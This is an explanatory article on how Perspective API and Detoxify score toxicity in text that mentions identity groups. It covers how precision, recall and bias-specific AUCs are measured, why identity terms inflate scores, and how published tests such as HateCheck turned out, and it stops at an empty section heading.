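# Precision and recall of toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API and Detoxify on text that mentions identity groups

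## What do Perspective and Detoxify measure, and how is their accuracy counted?

Perspective API and Detoxify are classifiers, trained models that sort text. Each estimates how toxic a piece of text is and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the more the text resembles comments that human raters called toxic. News sites use these scores to sort reader comments for moderators, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections of text too large for anyone to read. People use both classifiers off the shelf, without retraining them on their own data.

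The best-known weakness of Perspective and Detoxify is their handling of identity-referencing text, which names or alludes to a social group, whether neutrally, warmly or with hostility. Both tools give high scores to many harmless comments that contain an identity term (a word such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black"), and both miss much hostile text that contains no slur. How serious these errors are depends partly on what the score measures and partly on which errors one counts.

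### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 with news publishers in mind. Perspective is an API, a service that other programs can query, so a newspaper could send each new comment to Google and get a score back almost at once. Google reported in *When computers learn to swear* that the first model had learned from hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers had labelled. The New York Times helped test it. At the time, the paper's staff read about 11,000 comments a day before publication and could open only about 10% of articles to comments.

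Jigsaw (2021) reports that by February 2021 the Times had built a tool on Perspective that sorted comments for its moderators and approved those most likely to pass a manual review. Coral, a commenting platform from Vox Media, used Perspective's score to give people a chance to reword a comment before they posted it. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used it to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator.

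Jigsaw counted 500 million requests a day at that time. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat this as the peak in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, but Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion uses a day, with over 1,000 partners and 18 languages.

Some of Perspective's heaviest users applied it to language models rather than comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to check their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data. Academic researchers adopted it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it and 140 used it as a measuring tool, so its errors passed into their findings on other subjects.

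Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration.

Perspective's main score is for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this definition requires both conditions, but the instructions allowed raters to label a comment toxic if it met either one. Perspective also scores comments for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

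Toxicity is also broader than hate speech, which *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. "You are an idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. If a researcher tests the toxicity score against hate speech labels, a high score for that sentence counts as an error, although it is correct by Jigsaw's definition. The identity attack score is closer to hate speech, but most of the research that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed kept only the toxicity score.

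### Detoxify

Detoxify is a free software library that runs on the user's own computer. Its developers, who work at the content-moderation company Unitary, describe its origin in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. Jigsaw had run three public competitions for better toxicity models, but the developers found that nobody had released a trained model from any of the competitions. Unitary took ideas from the best entries, trained its own models and published them.

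Hanu and Thewlis's *Detoxify* offers three models, one for each competition. "Original" was trained on data from the 2018 competition, which consists of comments from Wikipedia talk pages annotated by Jigsaw, according to the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. "Unbiased" was trained on data from the 2019 competition, which used Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments from about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Jigsaw had labeled these comments for toxicity and for the identities they mention. "Multilingual" covers seven languages and was trained on data from the 2020 competition, which combined the two sources.

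Jigsaw therefore supplied the data and the concept of toxicity for both tools. When both flag the same comment, their agreement is weaker evidence that the comment is toxic than agreement between two independent classifiers would be.

The name "unbiased" describes the aim of a competition, not a test result. Hanu and Thewlis themselves warn that a comment containing swearing or insults will probably get a toxic score whatever its author meant. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.70%, which falls to 0.05% when the word "stupid" is removed.

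Detoxify's results also depend on the version used. Unitary replaced the weights (the learned numbers inside a model) of "unbiased" and "multilingual" in 2021. Hanu cautions in *unbiased-toxic-roberta* that the copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give different results from the library. If a paper names only "Detoxify", readers can't tell which model produced the numbers.

### From a score to a flag

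Perspective and Detoxify only score texts. The user picks a threshold, treats texts that score at or above it as toxic, and decides what happens to them. The default in Coral's *Toxic Comments* is 0.8. Commenters who exceed it get a warning and a chance to edit; if the new version still exceeds it, the comment goes to a moderator instead of appearing on the page. Detoxify users are advised on GitHub to start at 0.7 and adjust according to which kind of error they can better tolerate. Jigsaw's guidance, which ModsysML's *Google* reproduces, recommends that social scientists try 0.7 or 0.9, and that developers who filter training data use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation altogether, saying the models make too many errors.

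According to Perspective's documentation, quoted in the same GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would indicate that 8 out of 10 people find it toxic. A related property is calibration, which means that scores match observed frequencies, so about 70% of texts scored 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective's scores are not calibrated because Jigsaw normalised them on an artificial set in which half the texts were toxic. If they are right, a score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning, and the only way to learn what a threshold does is to apply it to labelled text and count the correct and incorrect classifications.

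### Counting the errors

Measuring accuracy requires a reference label for each text, toxic or non-toxic, which usually comes from human annotators. A flagged text is a true positive if it is labeled toxic and a false positive if it is labeled non-toxic. An unflagged text is a false negative if it is labeled toxic and a true negative if it is labeled non-toxic.

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. The prevalence, meaning the share of toxic texts in a stream or test set, is then 10%. The counts below are invented, but they follow the pattern usually seen in real data.

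| Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 45 | 25 | 855 | 62.5% | 75% | 5% | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 890 | 80% | 40% | 1.1% | 0.53 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. At a threshold of 0.7, the forum flags 120 comments and 75 of them are toxic, so precision is 75/120, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, here 75 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900.

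People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the false positive rate is 5%, but more than a third of the flags are wrong because the forum has nine times as many harmless comments as toxic ones.

Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because the first comments to lose their flags tend to be harmless. But precision can fall along with recall if some harmless comments have very high scores, for example because they contain a slur that the speaker has reclaimed. Those comments stay flagged while toxic comments with lower scores lose their flags. Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall values on a given stream, called an operating point.

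F1 condenses the pair into one number, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, lies closer to the lower of the two. At a threshold of 0.9, F1 is 0.53, while the ordinary average would be 0.60. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit every forum, and true negatives do not affect it.

A classifier's precision at a given threshold depends on how common toxic comments are. If a quieter forum has only 20 toxic comments in 1,000, and the classifier has the same recall and false positive rate at 0.7 as before, it catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. Precision drops from 62.5% to 23% with the same classifier and threshold.

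### ROC AUC

Developers often prefer a measure that requires no threshold, such as ROC AUC. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A value of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and random scores would give 0.5. The proportion of toxic texts in the data has no direct effect on ROC AUC.

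The published figures are high. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.974 for Perspective's existing English model on comments from Jigsaw's own traffic, and 0.877 on public competition data in five other languages. Hanu and Thewlis report 98.64% for Detoxify's "original" model, averaged over six labels such as threat and insult, and 92.11% for "multilingual" on the toxicity label alone. These figures can't be used to rank the tools because the test sets and labels differ.

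The 93.74% for "unbiased" is not a plain ROC AUC at all. It combines the overall figure with three narrower ones that Borkan and colleagues designed for each identity group:

- Subgroup AUC uses only texts that mention the group, and shows how well the scores separate toxic from non-toxic ones among them.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares non-toxic texts that mention the group with toxic texts that do not. It falls when harmless mentions of the group outscore real abuse, which means false positives at many thresholds.
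- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic texts that mention the group with non-toxic texts that do not. It falls when attacks on the group get low scores, which means false negatives.

The narrower measures are necessary because an overall ROC AUC can be high even when a classifier fails completely on a small group of texts. In the forum example, 18 of the 900 non-toxic comments might mention a minority harmlessly. If the classifier scores all 18 above every toxic comment and orders everything else perfectly, it gets 18/900 of the pairs wrong. Its ROC AUC is then 0.98, slightly better than the English figure for Perspective, but any threshold that catches even one toxic comment also flags all 18 harmless mentions.

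### Kinds of identity-referencing text

The kinds of text a classifier gets wrong matter as much as the number of errors. To find out what those kinds are, Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test sentences. They interviewed staff at organisations that work on online hate, then wrote sentences for 29 tests. They made many of the sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. All the examples below follow HateCheck except the self-description, which Hartmann and colleagues cite from Jigsaw's early evaluations.

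| Kind of text | Example | Hostile to the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention | "I live with two Muslims." | No |
| Positive mention | "I love immigrants." | No |
| Self-description | "I am a gay man." | No |
| Counter speech | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | No |
| Reclaimed slur | "I'm the freshest [slur] in the room." | No |
| Explicit attack | "I hate immigrants." | Yes |
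| Implicit attack | "Immigrants belong in a zoo." | Yes |

Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose pairs such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants", which differ by one word, because a classifier that reacts mainly to the identity term will treat both alike. Self-description is close to neutral mention, but wrongly flagging it directly affects a member of the group. Counter speech quotes or refers to hateful speech in order to oppose it, so it contains the same abusive words as the attack and differs in the rest of the sentence.

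Reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use without contempt, are even harder to classify. The same words could be an insult from an outsider, and Perspective scores text without information about its author or recipient.

An implicit attack such as "Immigrants belong in a zoo" may score too low because none of its words is abusive on its own. But some implicit attacks still score high. Unitary found that Detoxify gave 91.41% to "Women are not as smart as men", which contains no slur or swear word.

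HateCheck's sentences are deliberately clear cases. Five annotators judged each one, and Röttger and colleagues dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also left out humour, because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful. Ambiguity therefore can't explain a classifier's errors on these sentences, though real comments are often less clear.

The kind of text in a test set also limits what the test can measure. Flagging a harmless mention, counter speech or a reclaimed slur is a false positive, and missing an attack is a false negative. A test set of only harmless sentences can therefore yield a false positive rate but no recall, and precision is zero if the classifier flags anything, however well it performs on other text.

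## Why does naming a group raise the toxicity score?

Perspective and Detoxify learned to score toxicity from comments that people had already rated, rather than using a list of forbidden words. Training adjusted each model's weights until its scores came close to the raters' labels. Any word that appears more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones helps to predict those labels, so it raises the score. Swear words have this effect, and so do the names of groups that people often attack online.

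### How a group's name becomes evidence of toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, investigated the problem in a classifier they trained at Jigsaw on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, they compared how often identity terms occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

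These two figures are enough to estimate how many of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

toxic share of comments with the term = prevalence × (share of toxic comments with the term / share of all comments with the term)

In a test sample from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of training comments was toxic, then about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (9.6% × 3 / 0.5). The last column below gives the same estimate for other terms. Dixon and colleagues rounded their frequencies, so the estimates for rare terms are rough.

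| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

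In the training data, which came from Wikipedia's talk pages, a comment containing "gay" was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. The word is therefore good evidence of toxicity within that dataset. It would be poor evidence on a forum for gay readers, where most comments containing it are harmless, but the trained model applies the association it learned from Wikipedia everywhere.

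This can happen even when the raters make no mistakes. According to a Google machine-learning course, Jigsaw audited Perspective's training data after users complained and found that the labels on comments with identity terms were correct. But the data had too few harmless comments with those terms for the model to learn that the surrounding words matter. The course also reports that most of the comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic. The Wikipedia figures suggest this was true only of comments with "gay", though Perspective's training data also came from other sites. A word can raise the score without such a majority, as long as it is more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones.

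The neural network that Dixon and colleagues used can learn that a word means different things in different contexts, but it needs examples. About 640 comments in the dataset contained "gay", and by the estimate above only about 270 of those were harmless. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short harmless comment that names a group, such as "I am a gay man", resembles the toxic ones in two respects and contains few other words to lower the score.

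Jigsaw's later dataset, Civil Comments, shows the same skew without relying on a list of words. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers read about 450,000 of its 1.8 million comments and mark which of 24 identities each one referred to, covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. A comment about "same-sex marriage" could count as a reference to gay people without containing "gay" or "homosexual". Of all the comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of those that mentioned women, 15% for men, 21% for transgender people and 28% for homosexual people. The rate for heterosexual people was also high, at 23%, perhaps because commenters seldom mention heterosexuality except in arguments about sexuality.

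### Early Perspective scores

The public noticed the problem within months of Perspective's launch. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, reproduce scores from August 2017 for sentences that begin with "I am a":

| Rest of the sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| man | 0.20 |
| woman | 0.42 |
| gay man | 0.57 |
| white man | 0.66 |
| black man | 0.80 |
| black woman | 0.85 |
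| gay black woman | 0.87 |

Unitary reports that "I am a woman who is deaf" received a toxicity score of 0.77. Slides by Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman for Conversation AI give more examples from a "naively trained" model, which scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and a dictionary-style definition of a Muslim at 0.46.

The skew in the Wikipedia data does not fully explain these numbers. "White" was only slightly more common in toxic comments than in others, yet it raised the score of "I am a man" by 0.46, while "gay" raised it by 0.37. One possible reason is that Perspective also learned from other forums, including New York Times comment pages. Another is that a neural network scores combinations of words instead of adding a fixed amount for each word. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that phrases like "I am a gay black woman" scored high because comments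 containing them were likely to also contain swear words. If so, the model learned to associate the identity term with the abuse that usually accompanied it.

The same kind of learning also causes classifiers to miss toxic text. When Jiang and Vosoughi ran recent tweets through Perspective in 2020, the sentences that had embarrassed Jigsaw in 2017 got better scores, but the highest-scoring tweets were mostly profane. "Stay the fuck at home! Hahah" scored 0.95, while a tweet that called immigrants "illegals" and "INVADERS" scored 0.47. Swear words are common enough in abusive comments to become strong evidence of toxicity, so the model has less evidence when an attack doesn't contain them.

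### Adding harmless text

If the cause is a shortage of harmless examples, the obvious remedy is to add more. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, containing the most affected terms, to the training data as non-toxic examples. They assumed the passages were harmless instead of paying people to label them all, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were non-toxic. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of comments containing it down to the share in the whole dataset, and they did this separately for short and long comments.

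They then compared three versions of the classifier, training each ten times because results vary from run to run. One used the original comments, one used the additional passages, and a control used 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles to test whether any extra encyclopedia text would have helped.

For the test they put identity terms into sentence templates. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless with any term in it, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic with any term. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They measured how unevenly the classifier treated the terms by summing the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall one:

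false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over all terms t

| Measure | Original data | Targeted passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| ROC AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

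The targeted passages reduced the unevenness in false positives by 29% with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. The random passages did not help. This is good evidence that the imbalance was a cause of the problem, not just a symptom, because changing it and little else changed the errors.

But most of the unevenness remained. The measure also shows only whether errors fall equally on all terms, so a classifier that wrongly flagged half of the harmless sentences for every term would get a perfect score of zero.

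A more drastic remedy is to hide identity terms from the classifier altogether, but these terms carry real information. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, found that 61% of the toxic comments in the identity-labelled part of Civil Comments mention a group, against 40% of the non-toxic ones. When they masked the words most closely tied to each group, F1 for toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.55. Some of that loss may come from their crude automatic filter, which picked 751 words and associated "world" and "europe" with Muslims.

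Schäfer and colleagues had more success with a method that leaves the text intact. They trained the classifier to detect toxicity while penalising it for keeping information about whether a comment mentioned a group. A second classifier could then hardly detect such mentions from the first one's internal representation. Its F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.05, while F1 for toxicity fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. So a classifier can classify "I hate Muslims" as an attack without treating every mention of Muslims as evidence of toxicity. But neither Perspective nor Detoxify was built this way.

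### When the text alone is not enough

More training examples can correct the score of "I am a gay man" because the wording alone shows that it is harmless. But "Are you gay?" may be a friend's question or a bully's taunt, with the same wording in both cases. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective gives the same text the same score regardless of who wrote it or what came before it. Detoxify also scores only the text it receives.

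Suppose people post "Are you gay?" 1,000 times, and 300 of the posts are taunts. A classifier that scores only the text gives every post the same score, so at any threshold it flags either all 1,000, with 700 false positives, or none, with 300 false negatives. The most accurate score it could give is 0.3, the proportion of taunts, but that score doesn't distinguish the taunts from the other posts, and more training data would not change this.

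Jigsaw designed Perspective to ignore a commenter's history to protect privacy, according to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a later remark that changed the meaning of the opening had no effect. Users could try to supply context by pasting the preceding comments in front of a reply, but the score would then cover the whole text, including any abuse that the reply objects to.

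### How a perfect ranking can hide the problem

To find out whether a remedy works, one needs a measure that responds to the problem, and the most natural choice does not. That choice is to take only the comments that mention a group and calculate ROC AUC for them. Four invented scores show what can go wrong:

| | Mentions the group | Does not mention the group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.6 | 0.1 |
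| Toxic | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Among comments that mention the group, every toxic one outscores every harmless one. Among the other comments this is true as well. The classifier ranks both sets perfectly. Yet a mention of the group adds 0.4 or 0.5 to the score, and the forum has to choose one threshold for everything:

- At any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.5, the forum catches all toxic comments but also flags every harmless comment that mentions the group.
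- Above 0.5 and up to 0.6, it still flags every harmless mention, and it misses all the abuse that does not mention the group.
- Above 0.6 and up to 0.9, it spares the harmless mentions but still misses that abuse.

The three AUCs that Borkan and colleagues designed separate these cases by choosing which texts to compare:

| Measure | Toxic text | Harmless text | Right order? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
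| Subgroup AUC | mentions the group (0.9) | mentions the group (0.6) | Yes | 1 |
| BPSN AUC | does not mention it (0.5) | mentions the group (0.6) | No | 0 |
| BNSP AUC | mentions the group (0.9) | does not mention it (0.1) | Yes | 1 |

Only BPSN AUC reveals the false positives, so *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) treats it as a stronger measure than subgroup AUC when the goal is to reduce them.

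Real scores overlap more than these four, so BPSN AUC seldom drops to 0. In a simulation by Borkan and colleagues, a large upward shift in one group's scores left subgroup AUC at 1.0 but reduced BPSN AUC to 0.76. This means that when a harmless comment mentioning the group was paired with a toxic comment that didn't mention it, the harmless one scored higher about a quarter of the time.

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw had first proposed a different measure, pinned AUC, which mixes texts about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and calculates one AUC for the mixture. But its value depends on how many of the group's texts are toxic. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) reports that lowering the share of harmless sentences with "gay" in a test set raised the pinned AUC of Perspective's first model for that word from 0.87 to 0.91, though the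 model had not changed. The newer measures avoid this problem because each compares one kind of toxic text with one kind of harmless text, and the number of each makes no systematic difference.

### What the measures showed about Perspective

Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with additional harmless text. On template sentences the improvement was large:

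| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The first version usually scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence without it, which is worse than chance. Subgroup AUC alone would not have revealed this problem, because it was 0.98 for that word.

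In version 6, harmless sentences with these words still scored higher than other harmless sentences. Borkan and colleagues measured this with the average equality gap, which for harmless texts is 0.5 minus the probability that a random text without the term outscores a random text with it. The gap would be 0 if the term made no difference, and 0.5 if texts with the term always scored higher. For "gay" it only fell from 0.48 to 0.47, which means a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored one without it 97% of the time. But the difference was now usually too small to lift the sentence above toxic ones.

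In the Wikipedia data, "bisexual" was less common in toxic comments than in comments overall, so its frequency doesn't explain a high score. Yet its gap was 0.35 in version 1 and 0.41 in version 6. This may be because the model treats words alike if they occur in similar sentences, so "bisexual" takes on some of the associations of "gay". If so, adding harmless text for one word at a time will always leave some words uncorrected.

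On real comments from Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues found lower values and larger differences between groups than on templates. Scores were skewed most towards toxicity for groups that commenters often attack, such as black, Jewish and gay people. Version 6 did better than version 1 on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its additional text. It did not improve for black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no text. Over comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little.

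### How Unitary trained Detoxify's "unbiased" model

Jigsaw turned the new measures into the scoring rule of its 2019 competition, and Detoxify's "unbiased" model is a product of that competition. Unitary started from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook AI had already trained on general text, and trained it further on Civil Comments. Its approach follows the second-placed entry and differs from adding harmless text in two ways:

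- The model learned to predict which groups a comment mentions as well as how toxic it is. Unitary describes the aim as teaching it to distinguish the two kinds of label.
- Mistakes about toxicity counted for more during training if the comment had identity labels. A wrongly high score for a harmless comment about Muslims therefore changed the model more than the same mistake on a comment about traffic.

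The competition's score has four parts of equal weight. The first is the ordinary ROC AUC over all comments. Each of the others takes one of the three bias AUCs, calculates it for every group, and combines the results in a power mean, which *HateXplain* (2020), a hate speech dataset that uses the same measure, writes as:

Mₚ = ((1/N) Σ mₛᵖ)^(1/p)

Here mₛ is the AUC for group s, and N is the number of groups. The competition set p to −5, which gives the worst groups the most weight. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and a ninth has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 but the power mean is 0.83. A developer therefore can't easily make up for failure on one group by doing slightly better on the rest.

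The best entry scored 0.947, but it combined several models. Detoxify's single model scores within about 0.01 of that. The score covers only nine identities, because the competition included only those with more than 500 examples in the test data. Hanu lists them as male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. Transgender people, Asians, Latinos, Hindus and people with physical disabilities are missing from both the bias score and the identity labels that the model learned to predict. The published score would therefore barely change even if the model rated every harmless comment about transgender people as toxic.

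Unitary says the training produced less biased scores for harmless sentences that mention identities. But the "unbiased" model still scores text with swearing and insults too high, and Hanu warns that this could disadvantage minorities who are already vulnerable. This is predictable, because the method weakened the link between toxicity and a set of group names but not the link between toxicity and abusive words. Unitary tested the models mostly on the competitions' data and warns that they may give unexpected results on other text. It advises users to train them further on their own data.

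### What Jigsaw's model cards report

A model card is a short document describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed the format, used Perspective as an example. The Perspective card shows pinned AUC on template sentences for versions 1 and 5 of the toxicity model. Version 1 does poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 treats the terms much more evenly. According to the card, the templates cover "only a small set of very specific comments".

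*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (Park and Rudzicz, 2022) cites later and even better figures from Jigsaw's documentation, with AUCs between 0.96 and 1.0 for every English identity term, and takes them as a sign that Perspective is unbiased across groups. The paper does not specify which AUC it is. If it is subgroup AUC, the figures are weak evidence of this, because Perspective's first version scored 0.98 or more on that measure for the words it handled worst.

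Results in other languages were weaker. Lees and colleagues tested a newer Perspective model on about two million template sentences in 12 languages and described its bias AUCs as strong because most were above 0.7. At a BPSN AUC of 0.7, a harmless mention outscores the toxic text it is compared with in three out of ten comparisons. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, about where Perspective's English model had started in 2017. Lees and colleagues concluded that the model needed further debiasing.

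Even with a BPSN AUC of 0.99 in English, a moderator could not work out how many flags are wrong. The templates are simple sentences, and Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective did worse on real comments than on templates. AUC also summarises the ranking over all thresholds, whereas a forum uses one. Half of the examples in the template sets are toxic, which is far from the proportion in what most forums receive.

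A classifier's precision falls as toxic comments become rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. If a classifier catches 90% of the toxic comments that mention gay people and flags 5% of the harmless ones, its precision is 95% on a test set where half of these comments are toxic, but 27% on a forum where 2% are.

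## How often are harmless mentions of a group flagged?

In published tests, Perspective wrongly flagged from about 1% to 96% of harmless texts, depending mostly on the kind of text. It usually did well on neutral statements about a group and did worst on sentences that repeat hateful words in order to reject them. There is much less evidence about Detoxify.

### Sentences written to be difficult

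In December 2020, Röttger and colleagues ran their HateCheck sentences through Perspective, using a threshold of 0.5 on the identity attack score. Perspective wrongly flagged 603 of the 1,165 non-hateful sentences (51.8%) and correctly flagged 89.5% of the 2,563 hateful ones.

| Kind of non-hateful sentence | Example | Correct | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention | "We are a group of Muslims." | 84.1% | 20 of 126 |
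| Positive mention | "Muslims are great." | 54.0% | 87 of 189 |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 3.8% | 128 of 133 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% | 146 of 173 |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | 18.4% | 115 of 141 |
| Reclaimed slur | "I'm the freshest [slur] in the room." | 28.4% | 58 of 81 |
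| Innocent word that doubles as a slur | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 63.3% | 11 of 30 |
| Swearing at nobody | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here." | 98.0% | 2 of 100 |
| Abuse of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 95.4% | 3 of 65 |
| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | 84.6% | 10 of 65 |
| Abuse of an unprotected group | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 62.9% | 23 of 62 |

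Negated hate and the two kinds of counter speech account for 389 of the 603 false positives, almost two-thirds. Perspective flagged 96.2% of harmless sentences that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 96.4% of hateful sentences that negate something positive, such as "Muslim lives do not matter". Since it flagged nearly everything in both sets, it is probably reacting to a group's name next to harsh words rather than to what the sentence says about the group.

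Positive mentions were flagged much more often than neutral ones, although neither contains abuse. This is possibly because "Muslims are great" generalises about a whole group, as insults often do, while "We are a group of Muslims" does not.

Perspective also flagged a larger share of reclaimed slurs (72%) than of slurs in hateful sentences (66%). The rate for reclaimed slurs varied widely by word. Perspective flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of a form of the N-word and of two forms of an anti-gay slur, but only 3 of 15 uses of "queer" and 4 of 15 uses of "bitch".

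Röttger and colleagues chose kinds of text known to be difficult and wrote each non-hateful sentence as a close contrast to a hateful one, so the 603 false positives do not mean that Perspective flags half of the harmless posts on real forums. The overall figure also depends on how many sentences of each kind they included. Neutral mentions alone would have given a false positive rate of 16%, and negated hate alone 96%.

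A better score on HateCheck does not guarantee better results on ordinary posts. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained classifiers on some of HateCheck's sentences. The classifiers became more accurate on the rest of the suite, including kinds of sentence left out of training, but less accurate on ordinary tweets.

Röttger and colleagues also tested two research models, which they trained on tweets. These wrongly flagged 79% and 41% of the neutral mentions, compared with 16% for Perspective. SiftNinja, a commercial product, flagged none of the neutral or positive mentions, but it flagged very little overall and caught only 9% of the hateful sentences.

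### More natural sentences

HateCheck's templates produce short, stiff sentences. GPT-HateCheck is a later test that covers 24 of the same 29 kinds of text, with sentences written by the language model GPT-3.5. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, ran it through Perspective, again using the identity attack score. They also had another language model label the main emotion in each sentence:

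| Emotion in the non-hateful sentence | Sentences | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as admiration | 811 | 5% |
| Ambiguous | 121 | 25% |
| Negative, such as disapproval or sadness | 523 | 17% |

Overall, Perspective flagged about 11% of these sentences, far below the 52% on HateCheck. Jigsaw may have improved the model between the two tests, or the newer sentences may be easier to classify. For example, "Trans individuals are courageous and inspiring" has more positive words than "I love trans people". The results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Perspective still flagged harmless sentences more often when they expressed disapproval or sadness, as counter speech usually does.

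Jin and colleagues also found that Perspective's identity attack score was more accurate than its toxicity score for all seven groups. The two scores differed most on harmless swearing, abuse of individuals and reclaimed slurs, which tended to get a high toxicity score and a low identity attack score. A forum that uses the toxicity score, as most do, would therefore probably flag more of these texts than the results above suggest. Flagging the abuse of individuals would be correct, because it is toxic.

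Results were much worse in *HateModerate* (2023), which uses hateful and non-hateful examples for each of 41 policies in Facebook's hate speech rules. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective wrongly flagged 65% of the non-hateful examples for the first tier of those policies and missed 35% of the hateful ones.

### Tweets by members of Congress

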